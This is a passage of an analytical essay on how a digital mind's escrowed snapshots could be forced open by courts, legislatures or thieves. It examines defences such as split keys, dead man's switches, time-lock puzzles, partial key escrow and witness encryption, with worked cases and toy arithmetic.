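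In *R v Ivor Bell*, the judge, O'Hara (2019), excluded the recordings under a rule about confessions, so the jury could not rely on them. The prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a confession did not result from something said or done that was likely to make it unreliable, even if the confession may be true. Prosecutors argued that the promise of secrecy had freed Bell to tell the truth as his legacy. O'Hara accepted that it might have, but Bell might also have felt free to lie, exaggerate and settle scores, since he thought nobody would check his account while he was alive.

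The way the project was run made this worse. McIntyre and Bell were both hostile to the peace process and to the republican politician Gerry Adams, and O'Hara found that McIntyre had led Bell on. The college never set up the committee meant to supervise the work, and a historian who raised concerns in about 2001 said he was "frozen out". O'Hara also said that admitting the tapes would make the proceedings incurably unfair. Prosecutors then offered no further evidence, according to the Public Prosecution Service's *PPS statement regarding the acquittal of Ivor Bell*, and the jury acquitted Bell on the judge's direction.

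Eight years of litigation over the tapes produced no conviction of Bell, but the recordings became public when the trial ended. The police had also obtained the loyalist Winston Rea's interviews, according to the BBC's *Boston Tapes*, and then sought McIntyre's recordings about his own past. Thirteen years after the first subpoena, judges lifted a ban on police access to those recordings (Erwin 2024, *Boston College tapes*). A commentator who followed the case for years thinks the American courts were right to reject the challenges (Letters Blogatory, *Belfast Project*). That view is reasonable, since McConville's children also had a claim and the college could have told the interviewees the truth at the start.

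Mara probably couldn't count on an exclusion like Bell's. O'Hara worried about what a man might say when he believes nobody will hold him to it. A chip copies Mara's state at a random moment, without her saying anything, so a judge might well find the snapshot more reliable than the Belfast tapes. A running copy's answers would be closer to Bell's case, especially if an examiner with an agenda had led the copy.

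Mara's contract should say plainly what the Belfast interviewees' contracts left out, for example: "A court may order us to open this file, and we will obey." This clause could weaken her position in a later trial, because she could no longer claim that a false promise misled her. But it would let her decide before each deposit what she is willing to have on record, which the Belfast interviewees could not do. She should also reconsider the public log, because prosecutors could learn from it where to look, as they could from Moloney's book.

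### Other ways in

Police can also seek records that were never meant as evidence. Hospitals in the United States prick newborn babies' heels to test for rare diseases. The tests take days, but New Jersey used to keep the dried blood for 23 years. In a lawsuit filed in 2022, the state's public defenders revealed that detectives working on a 1996 sexual assault had subpoenaed the blood spot of a child born in 2012. They used the child's DNA to identify the father as their suspect. Officials had kept the spots for so long because it was useful to the laboratory, and this left the police something to subpoena. In 2024 the state cut the period to two years for most samples.

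BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, can save a recovery key to the owner's Microsoft account so that people who lock themselves out can get back in. Customers often store a key with the company this way without thinking about it. Forbes reported in January 2026 that Microsoft had given the FBI the keys to three laptops in a fraud investigation in Guam. Microsoft said it receives about twenty such requests a year and often can't help because the owner never stored the key with it.

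A new law can remove a protection outright. The law kept answers to the 1940 US census confidential. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans by neighbourhood, which helped it plan the removal of more than 110,000 people from the West Coast. The counts did not include names, so they did not break the confidentiality rule. In March 1942, Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which suspended the rule, a change that people could not have known about when they answered the census. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson later found that in 1943 the bureau had used the Act to give the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans living around Washington.

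Britain's dispute with Apple shows how a statute can reach a company that has deliberately avoided holding the keys. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that the government had secretly ordered Apple to create access to customers' encrypted backups, under a 2016 law that also forbids a company to reveal such an order. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from British customers. In August the US director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October the Financial Times reported a new order limited to British users. A similar order would forbid Mara's custodian to tell her about it, despite the clause that entitles her to notice of every request.

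A custodian can also change owners. The genetic testing company 23andMe held data on some 15 million people when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and it had warned customers in its privacy policy that their data might be transferred in a bankruptcy. The drug company Regeneron won the first auction, but a non-profit led by 23andMe's founder, Anne Wojcicki, then outbid it, and a judge approved the sale in June. The new owner promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data, so the sale apparently hasn't led to mission creep, though it could have. Nearly two million customers had already asked for their data to be deleted. Mara's contract should require any key holder that is sold or goes bankrupt to destroy its share at once.

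Finally, a voluntary scheme may become compulsory in practice. Opponents of Clipper feared that the government would make escrow compulsory by law, but employers and lenders can do so without a law. Private employers in the United States made lie-detector tests a condition of many jobs, until Congress banned most such tests in 1988. An employer could likewise ask digital minds for quarterly snapshots, and a bank could lower its interest rate for borrowers who deposit one. Mara would still be free to refuse, but she might lose the job or the loan if she did.

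### Whether one opening leads to the next

These cases invite a slippery-slope argument against ever allowing deposits like Mara's. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, says that a slope exists whenever a decision you might like materially raises the chance that other people will later make one you oppose. The later decision doesn't have to follow logically or be certain. Applied to sealed minds, which Volokh doesn't discuss, the argument could run like this:

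1. Once many minds have sealed copies in escrow, those copies will interest police, employers, insurers and litigants as well as people like Ben.
2. A sealed copy makes reading a mind much cheaper. Without one, the state would have to find Mara and copy her. With one, it only has to serve papers on the key holders.
3. Each extension will look small beside the last. Murder comes first, then fraud, then unpaid tax.
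4. The people who object will be too few or too weak to stop it.
5. So accepting Ben's modest escrow materially raises the chance of openings that Mara would never have accepted.

Gun registration, Volokh's main example, could lead to confiscation in similar ways. A register may make confiscation easier by showing the government which houses have guns. People may also ignore registration because it seems a small change, or come to see gun ownership as a privilege that the state grants. And if registration is a nuisance, fewer people will buy guns, which leaves fewer voters to oppose confiscation. Similarly, if refusing escrow makes minds harder to employ, fewer could refuse it, which would leave fewer to oppose opening the records for other purposes.

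The claim that outsiders will want the copies is well supported. Detectives wanted the Belfast tapes and a baby's blood spot, and a copy of a whole mind would contain answers to far more questions than either. The claim that stored material makes information easier to get is also sound, because the New Jersey police used a stored laboratory sample to get information they would otherwise have had to get from the family.

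The evidence that each extension leads to another is mixed. In Belfast, the police moved from one interviewee to others over more than a decade. But the appeals court allowed the release of only 11 of the 85 interviews that the district judge had ordered released, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press noted that the other 74 stayed sealed.

The claim that nobody will be able to stop the slide is the weakest, because people have sometimes reversed such slides. Congress restored the confidentiality of the census in 1947, though too late for the Japanese Americans on the Treasury's list. In 1982 the Supreme Court refused to let two local governments see the Census Bureau's address lists, even though they wanted the lists only to challenge its population counts. The individual returns from 1950 stayed closed for the required 72 years and opened in 2022. New Jersey shortened its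 storage period after the blood-spot case, and Congress stopped most private employers from demanding lie-detector tests.

Boston College had another sealed archive. In April 2011, three weeks before the first subpoena arrived, Smith (2011) announced in the campus newspaper that the college would hold papers from the commission that oversaw the disarming of Northern Ireland's paramilitary groups. The politician Micheál Martin worried that the archive was no longer safe there, according to the BBC's *Boston College says IICD documents will remain confidential for 30 years*. The college replied that the British and Irish governments had set the terms themselves and had no conceivable reason to break them.

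This embargo should last until about 2041, so it is too soon to call it a success, but the college's reply points to a real difference. The governments that could force those papers open had agreed to the secrecy, whereas the police had no agreement with the Belfast interviewees. The French Academy's sealed packets have been safe because hardly anyone except a rival mathematician would want them. Mara's snapshot has neither advantage, since detectives would find it useful and no government has promised to leave it alone. Closed archives therefore show that mission creep isn't inevitable, but they are a poor guide to how often it would happen to her.

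On the earlier figures, an honest Mara expects to gain about $4,960 from Ben's deal after the risks already counted. Suppose a forced opening for some unrelated purpose would cost her $100,000, the same as an opening for Ben. She should then sign only if the chance of such an opening over the five years is below about 5%, and a 1% chance each year would nearly reach that limit. If the opening could send her to prison or ruin a friend, and she put the loss at $1 million, the chance would have to be below about 0.5%.

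Volokh doesn't think slippery slope arguments should always win. People accept police departments, even though some police forces have become tools of tyranny, because having no police would be worse. He also notes that refusing a first step can provoke a backlash that brings about what its opponents feared. If digital minds refuse every kind of escrow and some of them then commit serious frauds, a legislature may require deposits on its own terms, with the state as custodian.

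### What the defences can do

A deletion date protects Mara only if it comes before a court order to preserve the records. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York, at the request of news publishers suing OpenAI over copyright, ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. These included conversations that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erased within thirty days. The order stopped applying to most new conversations in late September, but the company still had to keep what it had already saved. A separate order required OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld it in January 2026. Most of the people whose conversations OpenAI had to keep had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

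The ChatGPT order required preservation but not disclosure, and judges grant preservation more readily because it seems harmless. For Mara, a preservation order would turn a five-year risk into an open-ended one. The yearly deletion suggested earlier reduces the danger, and if the holders routinely destroy their shares of the old keys, nobody can accuse them of hiding evidence. But rushing to destroy the shares after hearing of an investigation may be a crime.

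Dividing the key also protects the file, though less against courts than against thieves. Microsoft could comply with the FBI's request because it had the whole key. If five other parties each hold a share of Mara's key, an order to the firm that stores her encrypted file would produce nothing readable. But if any three of them can rebuild the key for Ben's arbiter, they can also rebuild it for a judge. A prosecutor would need three orders instead of one, and three sets of lawyers would have a chance to object.

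Spreading the holders across five countries makes those orders harder to get for a weak or political request, which protects Mara, but slightly easier to get for a well-founded murder inquiry than they would be with a single holder. Suppose each country's courts would independently grant a doubtful request 30% of the time. The chance that at least three of the five grant it is about 16%. For a strong request that each court would grant 80% of the time, the chance is about 94%.

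Those figures hold only if each court decides for itself. The Belfast organisers also relied on distance, but the treaty removed that protection. Mara should check which countries have such agreements with one another, and whether the holders are really separate. A 2018 US law requires communications and cloud companies subject to American courts to produce data they control even if it is stored abroad, so five branches of one American firm would count as one holder. Choosing countries that ignore foreign courts would keep out prosecutors, but those countries might also ignore Ben's arbiter.

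Mara and Ben can't use a contract to create legal privilege, the right to withhold evidence from a court, as the Belfast interviewees discovered. State laws that protect reporters' sources generally don't cover academic researchers, and they would not have applied in federal court anyway. Giving the snapshot to a lawyer wouldn't help much either. American courts protect what a client tells her lawyer in order to get advice, but a document that already existed doesn't become privileged because she hands it over.

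Mara might object that opening the copy forces her to testify against herself. In the United States, that argument would face a serious difficulty even if the courts treated her as a person. The Supreme Court has held that the constitution's protection against forced testimony does not cover the contents of papers people wrote voluntarily. A prosecutor would say that she made the snapshots voluntarily, for a fee. No court has had to decide the question, and her lawyer could answer that a mind is not a paper and that a running copy's answers are testimony by any ordinary standard.

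### Against a later legislature

Mara's snapshots would be harder to protect from a future legislature than from a court, because a legislature can change the rules that the court applies.

| Defence | Does it bind a later legislature? | What the legislature could do |
|---|---|---|
| Promise in the contract | No | Override it by statute |
| Privilege granted by statute | No | Repeal or suspend it |
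| Constitutional right | Yes, until someone amends the constitution | Test its limits in court |
| Split key | No | Order the holders to combine their shares |
| Holders abroad | Only in practice | Negotiate a treaty, or put pressure on Mara |
| Copies and keys already destroyed | Yes | Demand new deposits |

A statute that made escrowed minds as private as census returns would still be worth having. It would stop ordinary subpoenas, and a government could remove it only by a public vote in the legislature. Congress voted to remove the protection for census returns in 1942, during a war, which is when such a protection matters most. The US constitution's restriction on laws that impair contracts applies to the states, not to Congress. Britain has no constitutional court that could strike down an act of Parliament, so the next majority can repeal even a right that looks permanent.

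Holders abroad are beyond the legislature's reach only while their own governments are willing to protect them. The legislature could also bypass them by making it a crime for Mara to refuse consent to an opening, or by requiring every custodian that does business in the country to keep an extra share of the key for the police. The extra share would affect only later deposits, since earlier ones would remain sealed under the old keys.

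Destroying a sealed record is the only sure way to prevent it from being opened later for another purpose. If three of the five holders destroyed their shares last year, no law passed this year can bring back the copies those shares protected. Mara would therefore like every snapshot to be destroyed within months. But Ben needs the copy from signing day, possibly as late as the last day of the fifth year. For as long as the contract runs, any court or parliament with power over three of the holders could order that copy opened.

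## Dead man's switches and time-lock encryption

A court can open Mara's snapshot by giving orders to three key holders. If nobody held the key, there would be nobody to order or bribe. Dead man's switches and time-lock encryption seem to make this possible. A dead man's switch releases a secret when its owner stops checking in, and time-lock encryption releases it after a set time. Each could replace some of the people Mara and Ben have to trust, but neither can detect a broken promise.

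### Release when a signal stops

The original dead man's switch is a handle or pedal in a train's cab. If the driver collapses and releases it, the brakes come on, because a stopped train is usually safe. People with dangerous secrets have borrowed the idea, but with a riskier default. A computer or a friend publishes the secret if the owner stops sending regular messages. The owner hopes this will deter anyone thinking of killing or jailing her.

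WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, seemed to have a dead man's switch. In July 2010, shortly after releasing tens of thousands of US military reports on the war in Afghanistan, it posted a 1.4-gigabyte encrypted file named "insurance", which supporters copied. WikiLeaks didn't explain the file, but many people assumed that the key would be released if anything happened to its founder, Julian Assange.

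Publishing an encrypted file removes the need for anyone to store it, but somebody still has to hold the key and decide when the owner has fallen silent. Gwern writes in *Time-lock encryption* that this works if one trusts the keyholder absolutely, but that it is hard to imagine how abstract mathematics could detect an assassination. A machine that listens for the owner's signal also has to hold the key, and a thief can break into it.

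Another WikiLeaks file shows why Mara should never publish hers, even encrypted. In 2010 Assange gave the Guardian journalist David Leigh a passphrase for a file of about 251,000 US diplomatic cables. Leigh and his colleague Luke Harding printed the passphrase in a book in February 2011. Leigh said he had thought it was temporary, but a passphrase opens every copy of its file for as long as copies exist, and copies were already circulating on file-sharing networks. By the end of August people had matched the passphrase to the file. On September 2 WikiLeaks published all the cables unredacted, including the names of people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence. WikiLeaks and the Guardian blamed each other.

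A lost internet connection can also trigger a dead man's switch while its owner is alive. In October 2016 Ecuador cut off Assange's internet access in its London embassy, where he was living. At about the same time WikiLeaks posted several 64-character fingerprints of unreleased files, and some people online concluded that he was dead and that his switch had gone off. He was alive, but a switch that relied on his signal over that connection could have published everything.

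Suppose Mara sends a signal every day, and 0.1% of the signals fail to arrive. The chance that at least one goes missing in five years is 84%. The switch could wait for a week of silence, but failures tend to come in long stretches. If she has a week-long outage once in fifty years on average, the chance of one during the contract is still about 10%. On the earlier figures, if exposure would cost her $300,000, she can't accept a chance above about 2%.

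The switch would also miss the people it is meant to catch. If Mara sells the plans in May, she will keep sending her signal in June. The rule about missed deposits had a similar weakness, but under that rule an arbiter investigates why a deposit was missed before anything is opened.

A switch also affects what other people want to happen to its owner. After reports in 2013 that Edward Snowden had arranged for others to get his documents if something happened to him, the security writer Bruce Schneier remarked that in Snowden's place he would worry more about someone killing him to get the documents released than to suppress them. If a week of silence published Mara's snapshot, her rival could read Ben's plans in it just by cutting her connection for a week. Mara could also threaten Ben with going silent, since his plans would be published too.

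The train's default would suit Mara better. Every quarter Ben could confirm that he still wants the copies kept, and if he stopped answering, the key holders would destroy their shares. If he died or his firm closed, her exposure would end early. If the shares were destroyed by mistake, Ben would lose his evidence, but no one would be exposed. If Mara were guilty, she might try to block his confirmations, so the holders should try to reach him by telephone and post before they destroy anything.

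### Squaring a number ten times

A time-lock needs no signal. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (1996), Rivest, Shamir and Wagner looked for a way to encrypt a message so that nobody, including the sender, could read it before a chosen time.

Rivest and his colleagues wanted a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before, so that extra computers don't help. They compared it to pregnancy, since two women can't have a baby in four and a half months. A more obvious method is to encrypt the message with a short key, throw the key away and let the reader try every possible key. But a thousand computers can divide that search and finish a thousand times sooner, and even one computer may find the key early by luck.

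The calculation squares a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. If the fixed number is 253, starting at 2 and squaring ten times gives 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. The third result is 3 because 16 squared is 256, which leaves a remainder of 3. As far as anyone knows, a person who has only the number 253 must do all ten steps to reach 71.

The maker of the puzzle has a shortcut because she knows that 253 = 11 × 23. She subtracts 1 from each factor and multiplies the results to get 10 × 22 = 220. By Euler's theorem, 2²²⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 253, so she can subtract multiples of 220 from any exponent of 2 without changing the remainder. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Subtracting 4 × 220 leaves 144, so she needs only 2¹⁴⁴. Since 144 = 128 + 16, she can multiply the seventh result in the chain,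 36, by the fourth, 9, to get 324, which leaves a remainder of 71.

The shortcut saves only two steps here, but its length depends mainly on the size of the fixed number and hardly at all on the length of the chain. With a number about 600 digits long, she needs a few thousand multiplications even if everyone else needs trillions. To hide a key of 7, she adds it to 71 and publishes 78, along with the fixed number 253, the starting point and the number of squarings. She then destroys her record of the factors. Anyone who works through the chain reaches 71 and subtracts it from 78 to get the key.

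The number 253 is easy to factor, so real puzzles use numbers too large for anyone to factor. Nobody has proved that the repeated squaring can't be done faster. The delay is also measured in computing time, so it begins only when somebody starts working on the puzzle. Rivest and colleagues point out that a ten-year puzzle needs a computer working for ten years, and they thought the method best for delays of less than a month.

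### The thirty-five-year puzzle

In April 1999 MIT's computer science laboratory marked its 35th anniversary with a time capsule. Rivest made a puzzle, meant to take 35 years, whose solution would be the signal to open it. He explained in his talk *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* that a computer in 1999 could do about 3,000 squarings a second. He expected computers to become 13 times faster by 2012 and another five times faster after that, so he made the puzzle require about 80 trillion squarings.

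Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the LCS35 time-lock puzzle on April 15, 2019. His computer had run for three years and three months, according to Rivest's (2019) slides, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*. A team using chips it had configured for the job finished on May 10 after two months of computing. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* describes a replacement puzzle that should last until 2034.

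Rivest said the estimate was within a factor of two, which is true of the total time elapsed, but most of those twenty years passed before Fabrot began. His computer averaged about 780,000 squarings a second, 260 times the 1999 speed, and the second team's chips were roughly 5,000 times as fast as the 1999 computer. Rivest had allowed for a 65-fold improvement by 2034. If Mara needed a puzzle to hold for five years, she would have to guess how fast the best hardware would be over that time, and a determined rival might own that hardware.

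### Keys on a timetable

Rivest and colleagues also described a method that controls the release time more precisely. A trusted agent publishes a new secret key every hour, and people can encrypt a message in advance so that the key for a chosen future hour will open it. The agent never handles the messages, and the sender can divide the key among several agents.

In *tlock*, Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler built a time-lock encryption system on the League of Entropy, a network whose members include companies and universities. When they wrote, the network had 23 computers, or nodes, each holding a share of a master secret that had never existed in one place. Every 30 seconds the nodes jointly signed the number of the current round, and any 13 of them were enough to produce the signature. The signature is also the key that opens every message locked to that round.

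Anyone can lock a message to a future round without contacting the network. The network publishes *P* = *sG*, where *s* is its master secret and *G* is a fixed point on a mathematical curve. The round's number gives another point, *H*, and the network later releases the round's key, *sH*. The sender picks a random number *r* and publishes *rG*. A function called a pairing, *e*, has the property that *e*(*aX*, *bY*) = *e*(*X*, *Y*)^(*ab*). The sender can therefore compute *e*(*P*, *H*)^*r* today, and a reader can compute *e*(*rG*, *sH*) once the round key is out. Both equal *e*(*G*, *H*)^(*rs*), the value used to scramble the message, and they can compute it without the sender learning *s* or the reader learning *r*.

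The network runs on software called drand, and a newer drand network publishes a key every three seconds. To lock a file for five years, Mara would choose a round about 52.6 million rounds ahead. The network would have no record of the file, so its operators could hardly be bribed to look for it.

drand's *Timelock Encryption* lists the risks. If enough operators colluded, they could compute every future key. A good enough quantum computer could break the encryption. And if the League shut down, its members would delete their shares, so anything still locked would stay locked until such a computer existed. One network has already reached the point of closure. Its operators launched it in March 2023 and soon found that its signatures didn't comply with a technical standard. As drand (2023) announced, they voted to close it that December, though they later gave users until October 31, 2024,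 according to drand, to move to the replacement. A file locked until 2028 on the closed network would have no key to open it.

### A clock is not a breach

Suppose Mara time-locks her signing-day copy until the last day of the fifth year and publishes it. The copy will open then whether or not she has kept her promise. Even if she has, anyone will be able to read her mind, including what she knows about her friend's diagnosis and Ben's plans. If she breaks the promise in the second year, Ben will need the copy but won't be able to open it for another three years.

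Timed release suits secrets that become harmless on a known date, such as sealed bids in an auction. Gailly and colleagues also suggest using it somewhat like a dead man's switch. A person locks the key to some digital money so that her heirs can open it on a future date. If she is still alive as the date approaches, she moves the money, and the key opens an empty account. Mara can't do the same with her snapshot, because she can't erase copies that other people hold. She could keep the locked file with a custodian who destroys it if nobody complains, but then she is trusting the custodian again.

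### A delay after each request

A time-lock is more useful to Mara if the clock starts only when someone asks for the file. *Mitigating Risk while Complying with Data Retention Laws*, by Vargas, Hazarika and colleagues, describes DragChute, a system designed for a related problem. Many businesses must keep old records for years although they hardly ever read them, and a thief who gets the records may also get the keys. DragChute encrypts the records, makes the key recoverable only through a chain of squarings, and destroys everything else that could open them, including the factors, so there is no key to steal. Anyone who wants the records, including their owner, must compute for a set time, and Vargas and colleagues have one or two months in mind.

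DragChute hides the key by combining it with bits that record whether numbers near the end of the chain are odd or even. In the toy case, the last number is 71 and the four before it are 236, 36, 31 and 202. With 0 for even and 1 for odd, those four become 0010. Combining that with a key of 1100 by exclusive-or gives 1110, which is safe to publish. DragChute can also publish the last number, because finding the numbers before it from 71 alone would require the factors.

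The system also produces a proof that the chain is correct, which a court can check quickly. Without the proof, a business could hand over useless data and nobody would know for a month. The proof can't show that the records are the ones the court wants. In tests, locking a file for about a month took less than 6% more work than ordinary encryption.

On its own, DragChute would have the clock's fault in a new form, since the firm that stores Mara's file could start squaring on the day of the deposit. The remedy, which is an inference and not part of the published design, is to put the puzzle inside the seal:

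1. Mara hides the snapshot's key behind a month of squaring, then encrypts the puzzle with a second key and splits that key among the five holders.
2. If the arbiter rules for Ben, three holders rebuild the second key, and the puzzle appears for the first time.
3. The arbiter's computer works on it for a month, while Mara appeals if she has grounds, warns her friend and her client, and replaces her signing keys.
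4. The snapshot opens, unless a court has stopped the work.

The two-week wait in the public log depends on the holders' honesty. The time-lock puzzle would delay an opening even if three of them sold their shares to the rival, but the delay helps Mara only if somebody notices the sale in time. Vargas and colleagues make the same point about an intruder who stays hidden for longer than the delay.

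The delay is also shorter for people with better equipment. The second team to solve the MIT puzzle was about twenty times as fast as Fabrot, so a month on his computer would be a day and a half on theirs. Mara should base the puzzle's length on the fastest known hardware and let the arbiter rent that hardware.

Wagner and colleagues describe a physical alternative, a storage device that unlocks only after someone has held it for hours or days. A thief can copy a file and solve its puzzle in secret, but to unlock the device he has to take it, and the custodian can see that it is missing. Wagner and colleagues object that such hardware would spread slowly, but that matters much less for a custodian who needs a few devices than for police access to everyone's phones. Mara would still have to trust the manufacturer.

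A delay protects Mara from surprise better than it protects the public from mass searches. Extra processors can't speed up one puzzle, but they can solve many at once. A government with a hundred thousand suitable processors could open a hundred thousand snapshots in the same month. Renting one ordinary processor for a month costs only tens of dollars.

### Making each opening expensive

Opening each file must take enough computation to discourage mass opening. In 1995 Adi Shamir proposed partial key escrow, in which the user deposits only part of the key. In *A Verifiable Partial Key Escrow, Based on McCurley Encryption Scheme*, Azimian, Mohajeri and colleagues give the example of an escrow agent that holds 8 bits of a 56-bit key. The police must search for the other 48 bits, trying up to 2⁴⁸ keys, or about 281 trillion. A machine that tests a billion keys a second would take a little over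 three days to try them all. That is practical for one suspect, but the same machine would take about 9,000 years to do it for a million.

A thousand machines can divide this search, so partial escrow requires computation for each opening but doesn't guarantee a delay. The search also gets faster as computers improve, and it may be easier than it looks. Silvio Micali published a scheme that was supposed to leave a search of more than 2⁴⁰ steps, but two other cryptographers found a way to recover the key in far fewer. Azimian and colleagues therefore wanted a proof that no fast method exists if some well-studied problem is as hard as it seems.

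Charles Wright and Mayank Varia revived the approach in 2018 under the name "crypto crumple zones", after the parts of a car that give way in a crash. In his 2018 talk *Crypto Crumple Zones*, Wright said the aim was to give authorities some access to encrypted data but not, in practice, unlimited access. Each message would have a key weak enough to break at a price, and Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler report that the designers could set that price anywhere from $1,000 to $1 million. Investigators would first have to solve an expensive "gatekeeper" puzzle. In Route Fifty's *Crypto crumpling could solve the encryption conundrum* (2018), Varia said the designers would change the puzzle perhaps every year or two, and that only law enforcement and states should be able to solve it.

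Mara would want each file to take work to open, but she would not want the gatekeeper, because it would shut out Ben's arbiter as well as the rival. Wright and Varia's later design, in *A Cryptographic Airbag for Metadata*, is closer to her case because it deals with stored records. It lets the company that keeps the records choose how much work each opening takes, so that the company can allow legitimate investigations but prevent mass surveillance.

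Suppose opening a snapshot cost $5,000 in computing and Ben had to pay. With a $40,000 claim and a $10,000 bond, he would complain only if he thought the chance of a finding against Mara was at least 30%, rather than 20% if opening were free. Searching a million snapshots would cost $5 billion. A legislature could fund that search, but it couldn't lower the cost for snapshots already sealed.

But the price would do little to deter a thief who specifically wanted Mara's file. If her clients' secrets are worth $4 million to the rival, he will pay $5,000 once he has the file and the shares. A price high enough to stop him would be far more than Ben could spend on a $40,000 claim. Crumple zones therefore work best against people who want everyone's files.

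Wagner and colleagues add that people other than the police could use crumple zones, and Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler point out that openings need not become public. A rich agency could read thousands of messages without anyone finding out. Kleppmann (2021), in *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors*, suggests the opposite arrangement, in which access takes little computing but each use leaves a public log entry that can cover only one device. People could then see how many devices the authorities had opened. Mara and Ben can use both methods, since the arbiter can log the ruling and also pay for the computing.

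Wright thought technology companies would probably oppose a law requiring crumple zones. Mara and Ben don't need a law, but it is hard for them to choose a price in 2026 that will still be meaningful in 2031.

### Opening on a proof

Mara's ideal lock would open only if she had broken her promise, without relying on anyone. Witness encryption, which Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters introduced in a 2013 paper, comes closest to this in theory. The sender locks a message to a mathematical problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as a very large sudoku. Anyone who has a solution (the "witness") can read the message. If the problem has no solution, nobody can. The sender doesn't need to know whether a solution exists, and nobody holds a key.

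Mara and Ben would have to turn her promise into a problem of this kind. The lock could open for anyone with a document containing the odd price, ending in 37 cents, that appears only in her version of Ben's plans. But Ben wrote that version, so he could open the lock whenever he liked. They could require Mara's digital signature on the document, but she would be unlikely to sign something she was leaking. A computer program can only check files, so somebody has to vouch that a file shows what happened. If the lock opens when the arbiter signs a ruling, Mara no longer needs the key holders, but she still has to trust the arbiter.

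Some promises do suit this method. If Mara had promised Ben never to work for a second client, any computer could verify the breach from two contracts with her signature and overlapping dates. Digital cash has used a similar technique since 1988, when David Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor designed electronic coins that hide the spender's identity unless she spends the same coin twice. Their design does not need witness encryption. Promises about what someone signs are easier to enforce this way than promises to keep quiet, which are the ones Ben cares about.

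Witness encryption for general problems also seems far from practical use in 2026. The original construction relied on tools called multilinear maps, and cryptographers later broke several versions of those. Gailly and colleagues, reviewing earlier time-lock schemes, reject one based on witness encryption because nobody had yet built secure multilinear maps. Later theoretical work has found other foundations, but there is no sign of a system that could protect a real file with a reasonable amount of computation. This rules out witness encryption for a contract that has to work for five years.

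There is a network that checks the condition itself. Gailly and colleagues point out that the nodes behind tlock could sign any statement, not only the number of a round. Someone could lock a file to a sentence such as "the arbiter has ruled for Ben", and the nodes would sign that sentence once it was true, which would release the key. An undated press release, reprinted by the Journal of Cyber Policy as *Randamu Launches “drand dcrypt” Testnet*, announced a trial network that offers decryption triggered by outside events. Because the signature is public, anyone with the file could open it once the nodes had signed, so Mara should first encrypt the snapshot with the arbiter's own key. The nodes would store nothing of hers and do the same work for one file or a million. But they would have to decide whether the sentence was true, and enough of them acting together could sign it when it was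 false.
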